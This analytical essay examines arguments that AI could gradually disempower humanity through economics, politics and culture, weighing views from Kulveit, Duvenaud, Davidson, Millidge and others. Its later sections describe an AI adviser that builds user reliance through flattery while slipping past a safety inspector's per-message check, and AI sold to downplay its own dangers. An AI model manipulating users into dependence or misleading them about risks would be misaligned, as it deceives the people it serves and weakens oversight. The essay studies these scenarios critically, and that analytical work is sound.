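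Rulers may have extended the vote more out of fear of their citizens than out of need for them. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found robust evidence that rulers extended the vote when they felt threatened by revolution, and some evidence that war played a part. This complicates the argument from need, because a government can still fear citizens it has no use for. AI would remove that source of influence only if it also made revolts easy to put down, for example by replacing the police and soldiers who might otherwise change sides.

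### Songs and beliefs that don't need people

Culture is the hardest of the three systems to picture without people, because ideas have always needed people to remember them and pass them on. Songs that bored everyone disappeared, and beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to spread less, though many harmful beliefs have spread widely. When AI systems write the songs, choose which ones to recommend and discuss them with listeners, ideas can spread for reasons that have less to do with what is good for people.

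People could lose influence without anyone forcing them to. A streaming service saves money by using AI-generated music instead of paying musicians, and a lonely man gets an AI companion that is always available and never gets bored. But if he talks to his friends less, they lose someone who listens to them, and he hears less from people who might tell him he is wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the relative outcome with Indigenous cultures, which can flourish while remaining marginal in the society around them. A people's language, ceremonies and art may thrive even though others run the main institutions. Human culture could have a similar place in a civilisation where AI produced most of the culture in circulation. The comparison makes it plausible that a marginal culture can be a rich one, but it is a poor guide to how people might become marginal, since conquest and dispossession,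 rather than a series of small improvements, pushed many Indigenous peoples to the margins.

In the absolute outcome, culture turns against people's basic interests. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land. The rest of society comes to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. The family is in danger if their neighbours, who have spent years talking to charming AI systems, find this argument convincing, even if nobody hates them.

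### Repairs that move the problem

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to pay everyone an income. Suppose the insurer's former claims handlers receive one that matches their old salary. They can still buy what they like, but their income now depends entirely on the state's continued support. The state needs them less than before, and they can't leave it the way they could leave an employer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one system in this way shifts the burden to another.

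Duvenaud adds that people who live on a fixed amount of public money have reason to resent each other. He compares them to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the rest. Each group would have to argue that its way of life deserved support more than its neighbours' did. But he concedes that people could also join together to demand a larger total.

Pensioners are an encouraging precedent because their votes protect them even though the economy doesn't need their labour. Many live mainly on state pensions and do no paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are very reluctant to offend them. However, today's workers expect to retire one day, so they have their own reasons to defend pensions. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well if nearly everyone depended on state support and did no paid work.

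Taxing AI has the same problem. *Token Taxes* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI usage before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense because people can win such a law more easily while they still have leverage. But a state that relied on this tax for its revenue would depend on AI output much as a rentier state depends on oil. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. People would then receive the money as a right rather than a favour, but they would still need courts and officials willing to enforce that right.

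The burden can also shift between the economy and culture. People who wanted to keep human musicians in work could refuse to listen to AI songs, but companies that profit from those songs have more money to spend on changing their minds than the musicians have to spend on replying. Kulveit and colleagues fear this mutual reinforcement most, because each system that might have corrected the others is also under pressure from them. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson warns that higher productivity could concentrate power enough to undermine vital political institutions, and he wants people to strengthen the local foundations of those institutions.

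### What people can observe today

Governments still depend heavily on people's work. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* (2026) reports that income taxes and social security contributions provide most tax revenue in high-income countries, and that personal income tax alone provides about 40% of it in the United States. Poorer countries rely more on taxing goods and services, so their governments need people mainly as consumers. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* found that employees' earnings were the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries it examined. Taxes on labour helped push OECD countries' total tax revenue to a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024.

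In most of those 29 countries, though, employees' earnings provided a smaller share of income tax in 2023 than in 2011, while capital and self-employment provided a larger one. This only weakly supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because self-employment is also work. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) says labour income is the main source of funding for social protection in most countries and is under pressure from ageing populations and possibly from technology that replaces workers. Governments may therefore look for other sources of money for reasons unrelated to AI.

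The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, thinks the tax base is safe. It calculates that labour's share of US income would have to fall by about five percentage points in one year to push tax revenue below the previous year's level, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. Over the past 73 years the share has fallen by only about 0.1% a year. This is a good answer to the fear that the government will run out of money, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a government that has plenty of money and no longer gets it from its citizens' work.

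The later steps in their argument remain predictions. Firms already replace some workers with AI and lobby governments, but nobody has seen AI profits drive the whole cycle of economic, political and cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues describe. No rich democracy has stopped needing most of its citizens, so nobody knows how such a country would treat them. The prediction also depends on AI improving without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* finds in all the gradual scenarios it examines.

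The step from a small share to destitution is the least certain. If the machine economy became thousands of times larger than today's economy, it could keep everyone in luxury with a tiny fraction of its output. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would eventually lose that fraction. He worries that they would have to rely on the machine economy to keep upholding their property rights when they no longer understood it or produced anything it needed.

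## Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

When the insurer replaced its 400 claims handlers, the AI system did exactly what the manager wanted. The handlers lost some of their influence over the economy, and the firm's shareholders gained it. If every AI system serves its owner this well, influence will pass from most people to a few, and AI need not gain any.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds it plausible that markets and cultural change could take away most people's influence without any elite plotting to seize it. But he doesn't see how the same process would disempower the elite.

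If a few owners ran the world, humanity would technically keep its primacy, as it would under Bales's tycoon, but nearly everyone would be subordinate.

### Why the owners might keep their power

Davidson argues that when AI does all the work, people will earn no wages, but some will still own shares, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to these human owners. AI systems might earn something, but Davidson thinks competition could push their pay down to their running costs. Suppose an AI accountant costs $2 an hour to run and earns $3. People will start more copies until the pay falls close to $2. The accountant then spends everything it earns on computing power and can't save. If AI systems did earn much more than they cost to run, governments could tax that income at over 50% and give the money to people.

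Davidson argues that even if AI writes the songs, the people with money will decide which ones to pay for. Some of them will fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as some people already do on TikTok. He expects them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing.

Finally, he considers the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If researchers have solved alignment, each of these leaders can ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where things are heading. The advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and the leaders would have every reason to agree on a way to stop it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheated could expect retaliation. Because the danger would grow slowly, they would have time to study it and respond.

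Davidson grants that everyone could lose influence even if researchers solved alignment. He guesses this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The figure comes from rough notes he wrote in a couple of days and isn't based on a calculation.

### What happened to the landowners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued the opposite in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He thinks people could own all the capital when the AI boom begins, live through it in peace, and still lose control of the economy. He compares them to the European aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners controlled politics and held most of the capital, which industry needed in enormous amounts. Within one or two centuries, they were a minor force at best.

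Millidge attributes the landowners' decline mainly to new kinds of capital. Factories earned far more than farmland, and industrialists who began with one small loan could soon become richer than a duke. Landowners couldn't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because most of the growth came from firms that didn't exist yet. They also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they knew very little about what a factory would earn there.

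Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose newcomers capture a fraction *L* of the new wealth in each round of growth, and each round is so large that older wealth hardly counts. After *n* rounds, the original owners hold

(1 − *L*)^*n*

of the total. If newcomers capture 1%, the original owners' share falls below half after 69 rounds. If newcomers capture 50%, it falls below 1% after only seven. Millidge thinks newcomers probably capture more than half today, and faster growth would shorten each round.

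He doesn't expect people to become poor. He suspects that a minor rich person with a country house today lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago.

But the industrialists who overtook the landowners were also people. Humanity as a whole loses its share only if the new wealth goes to AI systems that keep it for themselves. When Millidge posted *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that with strongly aligned AI, it would be as if aristocrats who held a third of the capital also had a third of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Millidge assumes that AI agents will be independent, but he sees little direct economic reason to build them instead of obedient ones. So he gives good reasons to think that today's rich may lose their position, but weaker reasons to think that AI will take it.

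Duvenaud expects AI systems to own property eventually. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it unstable for the most productive and charismatic beings in a society to lack legal rights forever. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let them own property, because an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible and still keep the proceeds.

### Owning without deciding

Millidge also argues that shareholders have little control over managers, who know the business better and care more about it. This problem would get worse with AI managers that think faster than shareholders and work in industries shareholders don't understand. People might then make very few decisions about companies, even if they legally owned all of them.

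Jan Kulveit gave Davidson the example of the British monarchy. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over the charges and could spend the money. The tax office still bears His Majesty's name, but he now has hardly any say in what it does. Another reader objected that kings didn't lose this power peacefully, since Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, which was a warning to later kings. The history is therefore poor evidence that people lose power quietly, though the modern king does show that someone can keep a title after the power that came with it is gone.

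Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. If they serve the state as an institution, the president may end up signing whatever they produce. Davidson wondered why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. But a president who tried would look much like someone attempting a coup, so rules that stop one person from taking control of the government's AI could also make it harder for anyone to direct it.

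Kulveit thinks Davidson's point about culture has a similar weakness. People may choose what to buy, but culture shapes what they want. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. They will, but many will use them to make money from clickbait, as people already do without AI.

A more hopeful reply compares AI with Voltaire, whose hostile opinions the court of Louis XVI tolerated because no royalist was as witty. If AI makes witty writing cheap to produce, a group with 1% of the funding might produce arguments for human control that are as entertaining as anything on the other side.

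### The price of checking

Owners could stay in control by checking what their AI systems do, but checking takes time. If two shipping companies had equally good AI, an owner who read the system's plans every Monday before approving them would lose contracts to one who let the system act at once. Duvenaud expects people to consider it irresponsible for humans to control anything important, such as surgery, even if everyone would prefer to keep people in charge.

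Davidson's owner doesn't need to check his AI because it is aligned, but that works only if he can be sure it is. If he can't, he has to choose between keeping control and keeping his customers. One of Davidson's critics, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects safer AI to perform so much worse that competition would stop firms from using it, even if they knew how to build it. Some owners might also knowingly let AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then, and their rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

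Leaders could agree to slow down, and Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope. But he points out that people can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that really served their interests, since it could help them organise against the government. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Steve Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them any wiser.

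Davidson also built the best case he could against his own view. In it, people come to prefer AI that flatters them, and countries can't verify each other's promises. Each country wants its own AI to check the other's for hidden instructions, but neither will allow an inspection by an AI it hasn't already checked. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

More importantly, he conceded in the discussion that followed that AI advisers might plausibly fail to give people enough warning of relative disempowerment, even if they would warn people who were about to die. His argument from truthful advisers is therefore weakest for relative disempowerment, the kind of loss that people could most plausibly fail to notice.

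### Who protects the owners?

Owners also depend on a state that enforces their property rights. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does now. A colleague answering for Kulveit said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Once nobody can earn a living, even a billionaire is in the pensioner's position. Duvenaud compares such an owner to a "useless head of state" in an economy that he doesn't understand.

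Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some money, make them invest it and let them spend only the returns. This would improve on ordinary benefits because people would have an income without asking the government for more each year, though the state would still have to protect the investments.

Even so, a state that stops protecting most people's property may keep protecting a few people's. One reader who replied to Kulveit and colleagues couldn't think of a plausible way for shareholders as a group to lose their purchasing power. Several of the arguments against Davidson are reasons to think his outcome more likely. Duvenaud complained in 2025 that ordinary people couldn't invest directly in Anthropic or xAI, which were still private. But AI systems would probably face the same barriers, so the gains would go to the people who were allowed to invest.

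Large fortunes also tend to grow faster than small ones. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Without wages, people who started with little would have no obvious way to catch up. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes the likely result as "a static society with a locked-in ruling caste". Everyone might live comfortably, but most people would be unable to affect anything beyond their own social circle.

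### Would people put up with it?

The public could also change the outcome, not only owners and leaders. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, whose *Why do we need social singularity?* appeared in August 2026, complains that gradual scenarios portray the public as onlookers. He thinks they neglect several social mechanisms, such as the lasting effects of early design choices and the differences between countries' institutions. Another, mobilisation, bears most directly on who keeps influence. People decide what a new technology means for them and organise for or against it, which provokes others to organise in response. The conflict changes how the technology spreads.

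He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of transformative AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists, and could even prevent it from being built.

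Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about revolt. By his account, they mostly assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. But the mechanism they describe could work even if the public resisted. Duvenaud, for example, predicts mass protest and a government crackdown, a conflict that people lose.

Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order for decades. He can also imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt breaks out. His criticism is therefore a strong argument against the idea that nobody would object, but a much weaker one against the idea that objectors would fail. If they failed because someone ordered the security forces to stop them, the result would look more like Davidson's concentration of power than a handover to AI.

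### Who is deciding?

Suppose the retired nurse in the comfortable country gets a letter, signed by the minister, that cuts her pension. The minister may have chosen the cut. The owner of the drafting system may have quietly told it to save money. Or the system may have worked out the cut by itself, and the minister may have signed without reading. The letter would be the same in each case, so even if the nurse knows that she has no influence, she may not know who does.

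Duvenaud describes a military version of this. If someone announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. But if a few people with administrator access command an army of robots, neither the public nor the government can easily tell "who's really in charge" without a show of force. The minister may not know either if she has always accepted the system's advice, because she has never found out what would happen if she refused.

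Duvenaud thinks it matters little whether a human or an AI system is at the top. He would be less afraid of a machine government that depended on people than of a human dictator who didn't. He may be right that it makes little difference to the size of the nurse's pension. But if she wants the pension back, she needs to know whether to campaign against the minister, the system's owner, or an arrangement that no one is directing.

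## Why might people fail to notice?

People might fail to notice because nobody tells them about most of the changes in their country. A nurse would notice a cut to her pension because she would get a letter about it, but nobody would write to her when the ministry lost its last official who could draft a budget.

People who think a loss of primacy could go unnoticed give at least eight reasons, which would interfere with different parts of noticing.

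| Proposed cause | What it would stop people from doing |
|---|---|
| There is no single event to react to | Seeing the change |
| Rising comfort hides a falling share | Recognising the change as a loss |
| Elections, titles and signatures remain | Recognising the change as a loss |
| People learn about the world through the AI systems in question | Seeing the change, and recognising it |
| The skills needed to check those systems fade | Seeing what the systems get wrong, and acting on it |
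| Each generation takes its own starting point as normal | Seeing the change |
| People come to want what they have | Judging the change to be bad |
| Beliefs shift to justify profitable behaviour | Recognising the change, and judging it to be bad |

Most of the evidence for these causes comes from other parts of life, such as fishing and unemployment.

### Nothing happens on any particular day

People argue about events, such as a vote or a strike, and a slow change produces few of them. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) explains how a government could miss such a change. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention favour whatever is most upsetting this week. Ministers get credit for responding to visible crises but not for preventing slow ones, so they move money and staff to emergencies. An economist who could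 forecast a slow danger keeps having to drop her work for the latest crisis, and eventually she leaves. Officials then hand more decisions to AI because they can no longer make them well. The country still holds elections, but the people who could tell that something was wrong have left its government.

Sahoo turns this into a model of *C*, the government's capacity to challenge what AI recommends:

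next year's *C* = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, and *U* is 1 in a year when they don't use their own capacity and 0 otherwise. If they delegate everything and never practise, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo calculates that the government passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. It also does so at every other rate of decay tested, after 8 to 50 years, which Sahoo regards as a sign that the result is robust.

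However, the decline in *C* is built into the model. Nothing in the equation can raise *C*, whereas real governments hire and train people. Sahoo also looks for the pattern in the US federal budget, and counts a fall in prevention spending from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007.

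The story about the economist is still plausible, since governments neglect slow problems. Sahoo goes further, writing that the loss "would be invisible because it would be gradual", but gradual change isn't always invisible. The climate has also changed gradually, and people have argued about it for decades because scientists measured it.

### More comfort and the same ceremonies

Losing influence to AI can feel like gaining it. Someone who types two sentences and gets back a finished film can do something that used to take a studio. She can do more than her parents could, but the AI system made nearly every choice in the film. If she looks for signs of lost influence in her own life, she will mostly find new abilities, and she won't find the loss in household income figures either.

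Familiar institutions could reassure her too. Sahoo describes a government that sets up a public register where citizens can challenge AI decisions. The nurse appeals against her pension cut and gets a polite, detailed reply within the hour. She loses but feels heard. She doesn't know that the auditors are also AI systems, or that almost no appeal succeeds. Sahoo calls this "legitimacy laundering", because the right to complain makes people more willing to accept the next handover.

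A journalist could expose this particular trick by counting successful appeals. People can also enjoy a ceremony while knowing that it is only a ceremony. The British monarchy, which Kulveit used to show that a title can outlast its power, is a poor example of an unnoticed loss. Almost everyone in Britain knows that the King doesn't set their taxes, because they can see who does. Elections would hide a loss of influence much better if ministers still appeared to make the decisions.

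### Learning about AI from AI

Most of what people know about their country is secondhand. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, tested how well such knowledge matches reality in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin, China. They interviewed 42 people, surveyed 1,018 online, and compared their answers with official measurements of the local river, wetlands and other natural areas. The number of fish species in the river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020.

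People who relied on television and other media tended to have less accurate views. Going outdoors didn't help most people much, though those who took a real interest in local nature did better. The link with media use is only a correlation, so the media may not have caused the mistakes. But these people were wrong about a river they could walk to, and people can't observe how a country makes its decisions that directly. Gao and colleagues could also check the answers against records kept by someone other than the television stations. In the comfortable country, AI systems might both write the news and compile the records, so the records might not be an independent check.

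AI that only gives advice can seem safe because people are free to ignore it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) considers what happens to that freedom over a long relationship, using the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to get to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

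In the model, *ε* is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after every message:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

The number *η* measures how strongly the message builds reliance, and *δ* measures how quickly reliance fades by itself. Reliance grows more slowly as it approaches 1, because the person has less independence left to lose. The adviser controls *η* through what it writes, so it can increase its own future influence.

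The adviser aims to win the person's approval. In each round it either gives the most helpful answer it can or sends a slightly less useful message that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the person. A person who relies on the adviser more second-guesses it less and rates it higher, so building reliance lowers its approval somewhat now but raises it later.

In Oberman's worked example, reliance never fades, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. A reliance-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval. If the person starts with no reliance, the message also raises *ε* by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. After discounting, the extra approval from the first message totals about 0.097 units in a 15-round conversation, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 units in a 16-round conversation, which is more. One extra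 round therefore changes the adviser's best strategy from never building reliance to building it. If the conversation has no end, the formulas imply that the adviser will build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when the person follows it about 47% of the time. An adviser that discounts the future by only 1% a round will continue until the figure is about 90%.

A safety inspector could easily miss a person's growing reliance on an AI. Suppose she checks that no single message from the AI can change the person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Someone who follows the AI's advice 10% of the time can't change course more than 10% of the time in response to one message, so every message passes, even as their reliance grows from 10% to 20%. A stricter limit wouldn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to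 do anyway.

The driver might not see any harm either. Oberman measures people's power by what they could still be sure of getting if the adviser turned against them. A kind adviser might always recommend what the driver would have chosen, so every journey would end in the right place and the driver would have nothing to complain about. But if the adviser stopped being kind, a driver at 47% reliance could be sure of making their own choice in only 53% of rounds. This is close to domination as Pettit understands it.

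Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". The driver in it can only follow the advice or ignore it, but real people often hear "turn left", guess that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the decline of skills they don't use, both of which could make the loss worse. It has no variable for noticing, so it can't test Oberman's premise that people don't feel growing reliance as a loss. Many drivers do know that they would be lost without their phones. Experiments with people who use AI would be a better way to test the premise.

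When people lose a skill to AI, or never learn it, they are more likely to notice that they depend on the AI than to notice its mistakes. A member of parliament who has never written a budget may fail to spot a mistake in one, just as a driver who relies on navigation software may fail to spot a bad route. But she probably knows that she couldn't write the budget herself.

### Forgetting what was normal

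In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a mistake in his own field, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. By the time the next generation started, the stocks had shrunk, and the new scientists treated the lower level as normal.

Fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, show the same pattern. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older men who fished with beach seines, long nets hauled in from the shore, recognised that people had overfished a certain shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there.

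Older people often remember a better past that never existed, so a difference between old and young isn't enough to prove shifting baseline syndrome. Papworth and colleagues (2009) compared memories with bird counts. They asked about fifty people in a Yorkshire village to name its most common birds at the time and 20 years earlier. People of all ages did about equally well on the present, but older people were more accurate about the past. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the researchers warns that time can distort memories too, and that "nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring". *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* reports further evidence of the syndrome from large online questionnaires about ten British bird species.

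Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 such studies, which contained 77 measures of how people saw their environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (86%). The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23) and weaker for climate change (24 of 31).

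The review counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. The studies scored an average of 2 out of 5 for quality, and Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries researchers may have left some negative results unpublished. About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in similar work, and very few came from scientists or policymakers. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the experts Pauly was writing about, who would have to miss a loss of human primacy for it to go unnoticed.

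Soga and Gaston's result is also partly hopeful, because the older people did see the decline. Shifting baselines hide a change only after the people who remember have died or everyone has stopped listening to them. If AI took over most decisions within 20 years, everyone over 40 would remember when people made them. Davidson similarly doubts that culture will change enough for people to accept the loss. Radical cultural change often happens because an older generation dies off, which he doesn't expect here.

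People could fail to notice even a fast change if they forget their own past and come to believe that things were always like this. Gao and colleagues call this personal amnesia, as distinct from generational amnesia. A loss of influence might be easier to forget than a decline in fish, because a fisherman can compare this year's catch with the one he remembers, while few people ever had a clear idea of how much say they had.

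### Getting used to it

Psychologists used to think that people could get used to almost anything, because people judge each new experience against earlier ones. A pay rise would soon feel ordinary, and so would a pay cut. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill, because people would need a constant supply of new pleasures just to stay as happy as they were. If this theory were right, people would quickly stop minding a loss of influence.

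*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) reports that long-running surveys changed psychologists' minds in the 2000s. The surveys showed that most people's happiness is fairly stable, but that some events change it permanently.

Unemployment is the most relevant of these. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used a survey that asked West Germans every year from 1984 to 2003 to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. It compared each person's ratings after an event with their ratings at other times. On average, people recovered from divorce, widowhood and being laid off, and the pleasure of marriage and a new child wore off too. Men who stayed unemployed did not recover. They rated their lives 0.76 points lower in their first year without work and were still 0.52 points lower after five years or more.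 Women's ratings were 0.53 points lower at first and 0.15 points lower after five years, but so few women stayed unemployed that long that the second figure could easily be due to chance.

Clark and colleagues held income constant, so these men weren't unhappy just because they were poorer. This counts against the idea that people will adjust easily to a comfortable life in which nobody needs them. The insurer's former claims handlers, living on a state income equal to their old salary, would be in much the same position. They might mind less if nobody else had a job either, but we can't tell from the German data, since most of the men's neighbours were working.

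*Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* gives even less reason to expect adaptation, and lists disability, divorce and the death of a spouse alongside unemployment as events with lasting effects. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) provide some evidence on the other side. They compared people's forecasts of their satisfaction in five years with how satisfied they later were. People who had become unemployed made systematic mistakes, partly because they adapted more than they expected. So people who dread a world without work may also be overestimating how bad they would feel in it.

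All of this research measures how people feel about a change, not whether they know about it. A widow who is as happy as she was before her husband died still knows that he is dead. Similarly, adaptation could stop people from judging a loss of influence to be bad, but it wouldn't stop them from seeing the loss. Whether their contentment should reassure anyone is a question about values. Unhappy people may not understand the loss either, since an unemployed man, for example, may blame himself or the government.

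Losing a job is also much more personal than losing human primacy. Most people have never felt that they influence where civilisation is going, so they may not feel any different when they lose that influence. This seems a better reason to expect them not to notice than anything in the research on adaptation.

### Choosing AI that plays the danger down

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also argues against his own view by describing how even well-informed people could let the loss happen. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned, and they use some resources for purposes that are worthless to people. People who deploy them anyway get ahead of people who don't.

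These people want to feel they are behaving reasonably, so they adopt beliefs that justify what they do. They say they are in no position to judge an AI system that wants to make paperclips, and they claim not to care what happens in 20 years. Many become successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

People also don't want AI to tell them that humanity is wasting its future, so they choose AI that downplays the danger, and companies are happy to sell it. This AI is reliable wherever customers can check its work, which gives them a reason to trust it about the distant future, where they can't. A few companies still sell more honest AI, but most people deny that it is more honest and ignore the rigorous studies showing that it is. When users of the more honest AI warn them, they take the warnings as attacks on their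 status.

In time, AI companies stop studying what people are losing because the results make them look bad. In the version where researchers have solved alignment, companies could build truthful AI but may not want to admit that they aren't selling it. Their own owners and staff could then lose access to truthful AI too. This would undermine Davidson's main argument, which assumes leaders have truthful advisers.

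The critics also lose influence. They dislike the AI business and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Some join in anyway, then change their beliefs to feel good about it. The remaining leaders number in the hundreds and distrust each other, and since they don't expect to die, they have no urgent reason to act.

Davidson doubts that the market would discourage truthful AI this strongly. AI has to be truthful on subjects where people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would want honest AI for themselves, and companies could use it internally even if they didn't sell it. These are good reasons, but companies have often avoided learning things that would hurt their sales.

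In this story, anyone who wants to can see the loss happening. Some people rightly object, but they lose the public argument to those who deny it or say that it doesn't matter. A reader who replied to Davidson suggested that some kings and aristocrats also gave up power knowingly, because the commoners whose work they read had sincerely convinced them that it was right.

### Critics would have to miss it too

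Several of these causes would have to operate at once to hide the loss from a whole society, and they would have to affect experts and critics as well as people who don't follow politics. If they hid it from 99.9% of a country's 50 million adults, the other 50,000 would still notice, and they could run newspapers, university departments and a political party. Something would also have to stop them from convincing anyone else. Of the accounts here, only Davidson's story explains in any detail how that could happen.

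Experts are vulnerable to some of these causes. The fisheries scientists Pauly described were experts, and an economist who uses AI to study AI's influence depends on what she is studying. Other causes would affect experts much less. A political scientist with a comfortable life can still count the bills AI has drafted, and people who were already warning about the loss of primacy in 2025 would know what to look for.

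The causes also work at different speeds. A person can come to rely on an adviser within months, but baselines take a generation to shift. If AI replaced most workers in five years, they would remember their jobs, and the German evidence suggests that many would be unhappy without them. If it took 60 years, few people would remember having those jobs, but researchers would have had decades to measure the change.

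The reasons people might fail to notice could reinforce each other if the same few AI systems advised voters, wrote the news and helped critics with their research. Experts normally catch each other's mistakes because they have different sources and training. If they all consulted the same systems, they could all make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

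## What do people who use AI today fail to notice?

People who use AI can often tell that they depend on it, but they are much worse at judging whether it has changed their opinions or saved them time. Researchers found this by comparing what users believed with what actually happened. Their studies weren't about the loss of human primacy, but the results are relevant to some of the things that might hide it, such as getting information from AI and coming to rely on its advice.

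### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, appeared in January 2026. Researchers from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and two other institutions looked for *situational disempowerment* in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

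Suppose a woman asks Claude about a plan to clear a local forest. Claude might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland. It might talk her into putting jobs first even though she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a letter to the council that doesn't express her view, and she might send it anyway because she is busy.

Situational disempowerment is different from subordination. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values isn't situationally disempowered, but he is almost completely subordinate.

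To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the model rated only the *potential* for distortion. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. Anthropic gives these rates:

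| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

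The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic doesn't know the cause, but the mix of rated conversations may have changed. As Claude improved, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about basic mistakes, which would make the troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

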